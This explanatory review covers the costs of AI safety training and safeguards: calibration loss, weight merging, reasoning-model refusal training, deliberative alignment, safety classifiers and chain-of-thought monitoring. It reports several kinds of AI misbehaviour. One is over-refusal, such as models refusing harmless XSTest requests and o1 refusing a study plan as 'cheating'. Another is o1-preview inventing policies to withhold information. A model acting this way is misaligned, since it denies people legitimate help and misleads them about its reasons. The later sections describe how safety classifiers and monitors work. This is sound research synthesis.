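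Recovering performance by averaging weights is also weak evidence of forgetting, because moving back towards the old model would undo a change in answer style or willingness to answer just as well as it would restore lost knowledge.

### Loss of calibration

Alignment can leave a model's accuracy unchanged and still make its confidence less informative. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

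ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 60% of them right, and is 50% confident on the other 40 and gets 50% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) argues that the alignment tax should include lost calibration. The paper compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions in Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. The scores below are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

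| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned | ECE, base | ECE, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
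| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy changed by at most five points in either direction, but calibration got much worse in every model because the models became overconfident. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

Because the reference is the base model, these figures don't show how much of the overconfidence came from safety training, if any did.

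Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy for overconfidence than merging. It divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which option scores highest. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't make the model more accurate, whereas merging sometimes does.

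### Merged models that beat both parents

Hu and colleagues merged each base model with its aligned version, giving the aligned model between 10% and 90% of the weight. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line, but ordinary averaging gave almost the same results. With 40% of the weight on the aligned model, the merged Gemma 3 12B scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, higher than both the base model (42.4%) and the aligned one (39.8%). Its ECE was 0.22, less than half the aligned model's. The best 27B merge scored 51.9%, compared with 49.4% and 47.8% for the two models it combined.

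Forgetting can't fully explain this, because restoring lost knowledge would bring the merged model up to the base model's score, not above it. The two parent models may make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out when their weights are averaged, much as Lin and colleagues proposed for the early layers. Hu and colleagues offer a geometric interpretation of the result but no formal theory.

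The best merging weight was chosen after the scores were known, which makes the method look a little better than it is. But seven of the nine 12B merges beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, so the gains are probably not due to luck.

The other tests give a less favourable picture. Here are more results for Gemma 3 12B, including ToxiGen, a test of toxicity on which a higher score is safer:

| Weight on aligned model | MMLU-Pro | ECE | IFEval | MATH, hardest problems | ToxiGen |
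|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 100% (aligned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half merge was no safer than the base model on ToxiGen, and the merge with 90% of the weight on the aligned model kept only about a third of the safety gain. Preserving the ability to follow instructions also requires putting most of the weight on the aligned model, and sometimes that isn't enough. At 90%, the merged Llama model slightly beat both the base and aligned models on a set of hard reasoning tasks and was much better calibrated, but its IFEval score fell from 73 to 39.

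The Pareto improvement that Hu and colleagues report is therefore real for calibration and for accuracy on some tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't extend to safety. They say that anyone who deploys a merged model should test its safety thoroughly. They also argue that merging adds no new risk, because no merged model is less safe than the base model, which is already public. Their figures don't quite support that safety comparison. On ToxiGen, merges of Qwen2.5 7B scored 57.8 to 59.3, slightly below the base model's 60.3. They also scored far below the aligned model's 82.8, and a company deciding which model to offer its customers would compare the merged model with the aligned model rather than the base model.

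Some of the merged Qwen models scored higher than both parents on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge (up to 62.5%, against 60.8% and 58.4%). We would expect this if merging makes a model better at answering questions in general.

Merging can also make a model safer if it has had little prior safety training. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combined the parameter changes from training in a technical field with those from alignment. They report that the specialist models became safer and remained just as useful.

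### Less varied answers

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary. A model that gives the same correct answer sixteen times scores as well as one that gives sixteen different correct answers, but the second is more useful to someone looking for ideas. Hu and colleagues found that the aligned Gemma 3 12B gave less varied answers to open-ended prompts than its base model, and that merging restored some of the variety. Merging also improved predictions of how groups of people would answer survey questions, with the best merged model scoring 20.4 on a benchmark, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the aligned one.

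Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared training methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity (whether a refusal also offers guidance). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, then used PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to train copies of it on preferences that included safety. To measure diversity, they had each model answer every prompt 16 times and compared the answers in three ways.

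The table shows results for two sets of ordinary prompts on the measure where they report a loss. This measure is based on differences in meaning. The last column shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered in one of the safety tests.

| Training | Diversity, familiar prompts | Diversity, new prompts | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.258 | 0.288 | 91% |
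| PPO | 0.264 | 0.302 | 2% |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.261 | 2% |
| KTO | 0.216 | 0.195 | 34% |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.308 | 46% |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced diversity. The reduction is clear for KTO and DPO, but PPO increased diversity on these two sets and reduced it on two others. When they averaged all three measures of diversity, the methods hardly differed.

The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, affected diversity far more. On the familiar prompts, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the average diversity score from about 0.15 to 0.47. So preference training doesn't have to narrow a model's answers much, even when it makes the model far safer. However, the reference model had already been trained to answer as an assistant, and the comparison would miss any variety it lost in that training.

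### A geometric account of the trade-off

Averaging treats every parameter the same, whether or not the change to it harmed anything. A more precise remedy would need to identify which changes improve safety and which reduce capability. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how far these two kinds of change overlap.

At each layer, a network represents the text it is processing as a list of several thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction, v, makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions makes the model better at particular tasks. All combinations of these other directions form the capability subspace, C. The tax rate is

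τ = ‖P_C v‖²

where v has length 1 and P_C v is its projection onto C, the part of v that lies within the subspace. If there is only one capability, at an angle φ to the safety direction, the projection has length |cos φ| and τ = cos² φ. The rate is therefore 1 at 0°, 0.25 at 60° and 0 at 90°.

Young also assumes that alignment can move the point by at most a distance B, which corresponds to the penalty on drift in RLHF. For a capability change ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is then

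ΔS = ΔC cos φ + sin φ √(B² − ΔC²)

The table applies this to five angles.

| Angle φ | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

Young takes a tax rate of 1 to mean that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. By the formula, this is true only when the safety and capability directions are 180° apart. The rate is also 1 at 0°, where the directions are the same and safety and capability rise together. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are connected but can't show whether the connection is harmful or represent a negative tax.

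On the frontier, when the safety and capability directions are 60° apart, the model reaches the largest possible safety gain, B, at a point where its capability also rises by 0.5B. Young derives a similar result under the name "negative tax", in which a desired change in capability contributes to the safety gain if it points partly towards safety. To predict whether alignment will help or hurt a particular skill, a developer would need the cosine itself, because squaring it removes the sign.

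The theory also predicts that part of the tax rate shrinks as networks get wider. In a space with d dimensions, two unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance, so each unrelated capability adds about 1/d to the rate. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 such capabilities would add about 0.024. Any overlap that comes from the tasks themselves remains in wider networks. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may depend on the same skills as manipulation, such as anticipating what a reader believes.

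The theory makes the strong assumptions that the network represents safety and capability as linear directions and that the changes are small. Its results apply to average prompts rather than to deliberate attacks. Young reports no measurements of the angles. The theory is consistent with several earlier experiments, including those of Lin and colleagues, but Young acknowledges that other theories would fit them too.

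### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Sun and colleagues use similar geometry during training, but they apply it to the parameters instead of the network's representations. Every few steps, their method takes small samples of data on helpfulness and truthfulness and calculates the directions in which changing the parameters would affect the model's performance on them. It then removes those directions from each safety update:

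g_new = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the gradient that safety training would normally follow, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to protect. If g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), then g_new is (0, 4). The safety update no longer affects the protected skill, at least for small steps. The method removes the part of g in the protected directions whether it would hurt or help the skill, so it also prevents any negative tax in those directions.

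These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Sun and colleagues trained for safety first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

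The model recovered nearly all of its instruction-following ability and kept almost all of the safety gain, though its MMLU score fell a little further. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the method recovered 60% of the loss on IFEval but reduced safety more, lowering the WildChat score from 59.4 to 45.8.

The summary figure that Sun and colleagues emphasise makes the improvement look broader than it is. It is the average percentage change across ten tests, and for Qwen the projection raises it from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that increase come from SimpleQA alone, where the score rises from 0.5 to 3.0, which is a large change as a percentage of the original score of 3.3.

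The method also takes longer than ordinary training. In one comparison, supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes without the projection and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. Training with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

An experiment with DPO on the Qwen model gives better evidence of forgetting than weight averaging does, because each run protected only one skill. Protecting the truthfulness direction raised the SimpleQA score from 1.6 to 3.2, close to the original, but didn't help with following instructions. Protecting the helpfulness direction left SimpleQA at 1.9. If the tax had come from a general change in how the model answers, the choice of direction should have mattered less. Sun and colleagues describe interference between updates as only one source of the tax; others include the choice of training data and poorly calibrated refusals.

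## Safety training of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. For a mathematics problem, it may produce pages of attempts, checks and corrections. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 the following January. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, most reasoning models have much the same structure as ordinary chat models, and developers usually build them from an existing chat model.

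The difference lies in the training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A simple program checks whether the final answer is correct or the code runs, and training makes the chains of thought that led to success more likely. Another method, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune a chat model on examples of long reasoning, often written by a stronger model. Most of the open models in the experiments below learned to reason this way.

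Reasoning training tends to weaken whatever safety training the chat model already had, so developers commonly add more afterwards. The added training can damage reasoning through ordinary forgetting. Refusing also takes little reasoning, so a model fine-tuned on a thousand quick refusals may learn to reason less on all tasks.

### Two sets of refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from safety training in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from one of Alibaba's Qwen assistants. They fine-tuned all its parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets.

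The researchers built the first dataset, DirectRefusal, themselves. Its thinking is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. The second was a sample of SafeChain, an existing dataset whose responses come from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Its thinking is long and differs from one response to the next. In one example, the model considers why someone might want classified information about the FBI, what harm could result and how to decline.

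The table shows accuracy on three tests, including the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as judged by another model.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
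| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the assistant it was trained from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The 7-point loss is less certain because nearly half of it comes from AIME, where a ten-point difference is three problems.

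The two treatments reached very different levels of safety, so SafeChain may have reduced reasoning less only because it improved safety less. But Huang and colleagues' results for two other 32-billion-parameter models don't suggest that reasoning declines in fixed proportion to gains in safety. On LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, it lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did little damage to the second model's reasoning because the training text came from a closely related model.

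### Why the refusals did so much damage

Xie and colleagues (2026), again including Huang, tested that suggestion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training a model, they had it rewrite each example's thinking and answer in its own words, and then trained it on the rewrites. They kept the original if a rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task.

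Their main experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller version of Huang and colleagues' model. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. STAR-1 and R1-ACT, two other safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, include explicit reasoning about whether a request is harmful.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
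|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, with little change in safety, but a tax of 9 to 16 points remained. R1-ACT gives reason to doubt the simple explanation that short thinking causes the damage, since its examples include reasoning about harm and it still caused almost as large a loss as DirectRefusal.

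Xie and colleagues attribute the tax mainly to how much the safety data differs from the model's own way of writing. Their experiment doesn't quite isolate this, because rewriting one stock sentence hundreds of times probably made the thinking longer and more varied as well as more familiar to the model.

Accuracy also fell with more training, from 56.6% with 100 DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% with 600. Ten examples were enough to raise the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, so much of the damage seems to come from training that continues long after the model has learned to refuse. The exact figures deserve some caution, because a second experiment with what appears to be the same 600 examples starts from an accuracy of 29.0%.

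Ten examples were also enough to make the model refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, s1.1-7B originally answered everything. It answered 52% after training on ten DirectRefusal examples and 50% after 1,000.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, provide an independent result. They kept the DirectRefusal data and changed the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a restricted correction:

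W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, while α scales the correction. With r = 1, a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The idea is that a small correction can produce a behaviour as simple as refusing, whereas full fine-tuning also makes many changes that refusing doesn't require and that may damage reasoning.

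On three DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores on mathematics, science and programming tests close to the original level. The 14B model did a little worse on programming and the 8B model did a little worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly across the tests. Rank-1 updates (r = 1) worked as well as higher-rank ones or better.

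This is strong evidence against a large unavoidable tax, because training on the same kind of data had halved s1.1-32B's accuracy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The models' good performance in mathematics also does not rule out the excessive refusals that Xie and colleagues found with the same data.

LoRA does not protect every ability. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used it to train an ordinary assistant for safety, it did not preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. They theorize that LoRA works when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is spread over many independent directions in the weights. Reasoning would meet the second condition, but instruction-following would not. This may explain why Lin and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the alignment gain along with the losses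 in an ordinary chat model.

### Training safety and reasoning together

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate safety phase at the end. (This is not the Sun team whose projection method appears in the previous section.) *SAVeR²* defines the tax as any fall in reasoning score from the starting model, and counts a gain as zero.

The method has three stages. The first is a short warm-up that fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's responses to 100 harmful prompts. Each response assesses the request, explains what is wrong with it, refuses and offers a safe alternative.

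Next they select problems by difficulty. The model attempts each candidate several times, and the problem's difficulty is 1 minus the average reward. They discard easy problems, which the model can no longer learn from, and mostly keep those near a target difficulty that depends on the model's size. When they chose problems at random instead, training did not stabilize.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. For harmful requests, GPT-4o grades whether the thinking considers safety, whether the thinking and the answer are both free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the refusal is useful. At each step, the method compares the gradient for safety, g_s, with the gradient for reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, it corrects the safety gradient:

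g_new = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

Suppose g_r is (0, 1). The method changes a safety gradient of (3, −4) to (3, 0) because it would harm reasoning, but leaves a gradient of (3, 4) unchanged because it would help. The method can therefore preserve a negative tax, whereas the earlier projection removes the component along g_r in both cases. The protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps and for the reasoning problems in the training mixture.

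These are the results for three DeepSeek models. Safety is the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.0% | 98.0% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 98.4% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
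| 14B | 56.0% | 100.0% | 73.3% | 73.8% |

By the paper's definition, the tax is 0.7 points for the 7B model and zero for the others. Scores on individual tests changed more. The 7B model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14B model lost 3 points on MMLU.

As in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, practice in mathematics and programming may have hidden part of the tax, because the starting models had no such practice. When the researchers left out the reasoning problems, the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell further, to 30.1%.

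SAVeR² training also made the 7B model less usable, which the definition leaves out. On three tests of over-refusal, the model refused 5% of harmless requests before the training and 48% after it. When the training mixture also included harmless requests that only look dangerous, the refusal rate was 22%, and safety on WildJailbreak fell slightly to 95.6%. The safety scores in the table match the version that refused 48%, so the table's reasoning scores, including the almost unchanged score in mathematics, evidently belong to that version too.

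Avoiding the performance tax also takes more computing power. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and SafeChain took fifteen. SAVeR² needs repeated sampling, outside graders and up to 160 steps of reinforcement learning on eight chips.

### Deliberative alignment and o1

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) had already described a different approach, which teaches a reasoning model the text of the rules and trains it to think about them before answering. Under RLHF and Constitutional AI, developers use written rules to label the training data, and the model has to infer the rules from the labels.

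The procedure starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. OpenAI gives this model a prompt together with the relevant part of its safety policy and has it reason to an answer. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the reasoning model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that can consult the policy. The procedure doesn't require people to write or label the answers.

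In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, notices the attempt to trick it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law and refuses.

OpenAI claimed a Pareto improvement, with fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. One axis of its frontier is safety on StrongREJECT against the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. The other is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model handles properly. Both axes concern which requests the model answers, and neither measures its ability in mathematics or programming.

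In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) gave more detailed comparisons with GPT-4o, its previous flagship model. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, standard harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
| Safe responses, harder harmful requests | 71% | 92% |
| Safe responses, toxic conversations from WildChat | 95% | 98% |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 91% | 93% |
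| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 92% | 94% |
| Safe responses, text with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests answered, text with images | 48% | 96% |

For text, o1 was better on every measure, with the largest gain on the harder harmful requests. For images, it was slightly less safe but no longer refused about half of the harmless requests. The image result is therefore not a Pareto improvement, though most users would welcome the trade.

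A model that reasons about rules can also fail in a new way, by inventing a rule and following it. OpenAI used a monitor to search about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, for signs of deception. In only 91 of them, or about 0.09%, the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In an example from o1, the model refused to help a user with a study plan for a university application after wrongly concluding that this would be cheating.

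o1's gains over GPT-4o can't be credited to deliberative alignment alone, because o1 also had different reasoning training and uses extra computation to think before each answer. A fairer baseline is the helpful reasoning model from the first step of OpenAI's procedure, before any safety training. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare o1 with that model on mathematics or programming, so it gives no estimate of the performance tax.

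OpenAI has not said whether it rewarded o1 for good reasoning, so it is unclear whether such rewards explain the model's safety. A process reward scores each step of a chain of thought, while an outcome reward scores only the result. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says only that reinforcement learning taught the model to think productively. OpenAI's announcement of deliberative alignment mentions "process- and outcome-based supervision", but the process part could be the fine-tuning on whole chains of thought, which doesn't require a reward for each step.

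A later OpenAI paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), reported a better-controlled comparison between two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse. The other was rewarded for helpfulness multiplied by safety, so it received nothing for a dangerous answer and little for a bare refusal. Human reviewers judged 90% of the second model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the first's, and found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Changing the training method can thus reduce the loss of helpfulness without making the model less safe. But both versions had safety training and all the prompts concerned safety, so the experiment doesn't measure a tax on reasoning either.

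The safety gains in o1 were also narrow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, noted that the results measure only whether the model follows OpenAI's content policy, and that the jailbreaks tested predate models that reason about policy. A model could do well on these tests and still use deception to pursue an assigned goal.

### From small open models to frontier models

The large taxes all come from supervised fine-tuning of every parameter in an open model, but even these taxes vary considerably in size. Xie and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B with the same learning rate and number of passes. Their GPQA result was almost identical, but their MATH-500 score fell by 18 points instead of 43. Part of the difference may come from details of testing, such as Xie and colleagues' limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer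 combined.

The starting model matters at least as much. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, training on the STAR-1 dataset lowered s1.1-7B's MATH-500 score by 27 points. In the SAVeR² comparison, the same dataset lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7B model by 2.4 points. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of the size of the alignment tax.

Frontier developers start from different models than the tax experiments do, and train them differently. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, tested 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. It also found that distillation and later training may systematically weaken safety. The models in the tax experiments are mostly products of distillation or light fine-tuning, so they may need an unusually large correction. Huang and colleagues warn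 that their results may not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek and OpenAI use.

The nearest test at frontier scale is SAVeR², which trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips. The share of harmful prompts on which the model correctly handled the danger in its thinking rose from 38% to 73%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That is a small tax on general knowledge, but MMLU is a poor test of the long chains of reasoning that DirectRefusal damaged in the smaller models.

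## Safeguards in deployed assistants: extra computing and refused requests

Developers do most safety training once, before release. The most capable assistants also have safeguards that run whenever somebody uses them. These safeguards take extra computation, and they sometimes block or weaken an answer to a person with a good reason for asking. Both effects continue for as long as the product is in use, and researchers don't measure them when they compare a model's test scores before and after safety training.

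### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier reads a request, an answer or both, and estimates the probability that the content is harmful. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to another model. The classifier may be a second language model, usually smaller than the assistant, or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the assistant's internal activity.

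*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both were fine-tuned language models. One read the user's input, and the other estimated, at every token of Claude's answer, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Because the system could stop an answer at any point, users could read it while Claude was still writing it.

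The constitution here is a list of permitted and restricted topics. It is used to train the guard classifiers, whereas Constitutional AI uses written principles to train the assistant. The permitted topics include explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted topics include acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes example requests and answers for both kinds of topic, and the classifiers are trained on these examples. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted topics essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

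The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the assistant by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in the random sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that needed much less compute. Their first change was to replace the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request, which was more accurate but took 50% more compute.

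They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. The approach is older than language models: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work on object detection in 2001, in which a cheap first check rejected most of the negative examples. The average cost of checking a request is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

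where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second and f is the share of traffic that gets the second check. In Anthropic's system, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f about 10%, so the cost was 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. More than three quarters of this went on the first check, so that was where to look for further savings.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first classifier with a probe. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model, using learned weights, and turns the sum into a probability. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. Training averages the probe's score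 over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word in a harmless answer is less likely to cause a block.

With a probe, c₁ is close to zero. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so the total extra computing is about 0.055c₂, an eighth of the previous total. The table shows all four systems.

| System | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
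| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system cut compute overhead from 23.7% to about 1% and refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, compared with the 2025 figures. The fall in compute is well supported, but the fall in refusals is smaller when measured against the table's figure for Anthropic's later implementation of the old design. That version refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new system improves on it by about a third. The last step cut compute eightfold but made refusals slightly more common, raising them from 0.036% to 0.050%.

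A developer can lower the refusal rate by raising the classifier's threshold, but this lets more harmful content through. The percentage of extra computing also depends on the size of the assistant's model. Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller one.

### Paying for reasoning that is easier to check

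Developers can also monitor the assistant itself, for example for signs that it is cheating on a task. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misalignment whenever customers have it use tools, and that OpenAI says this takes a significant amount of compute.

A developer may have to give something up to use a model that is easier to monitor. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that could read a model's chain of thought detected far more than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. OpenAI trained a family of models with a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal scores on science, mathematics and programming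 tests. The smaller model needed more inference compute to reach a score similar to that of the large model thinking briefly. Compared with the large model using the same extra compute, it was slightly less capable but, in OpenAI's words, offered "far more monitorability". OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability. It trained each model only once, and the comparison leaves out the longer wait for an answer, so the results give only a rough estimate of the trade-off.

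### A million requests a day

To illustrate these small percentages, suppose a company answers a million requests a day and spends one cent on computing for each. Suppose 100 of those requests seek seriously harmful help and the classifiers stop 95 of them. These numbers are invented, but the table uses the refusal rates and overheads that Anthropic published for its 2025 and 2026 systems.

| | 0.38% refused, 23.7% overhead | 0.05% refused, 1% overhead |
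|---|---|---|
| Requests refused per day | 3,800 | 500 |
| Correct refusals | 95 | 95 |
| Mistaken refusals | 3,705 | 405 |
| Added computing per day | $2,370 | $100 |
| Added computing per year | $865,000 | $36,500 |

Only mistaken refusals are part of the alignment tax, since the classifiers are meant to refuse harmful requests. A falling refusal rate is therefore an improvement only if the classifiers still stop the same harmful requests. The published rates don't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones. Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused.

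In the example, four out of five refusals are mistaken even with the newer system, which wrongly stops only about one harmless request in 2,500. Harmful requests are so rare that a classifier this accurate still produces mostly false alarms.

Wrongful refusals affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If the million requests came from 100,000 users and the 405 mistakes fell at random, about 0.4% of users would be wrongly refused on a given day. If all 405 fell instead on 1,000 chemists and biologists who each make ten requests a day, the company's overall refusal rate would be the same, but about 4% of these users' requests would fail, and about a third of these users would be wrongly refused at least once on a given day.

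### Testing for over-refusal

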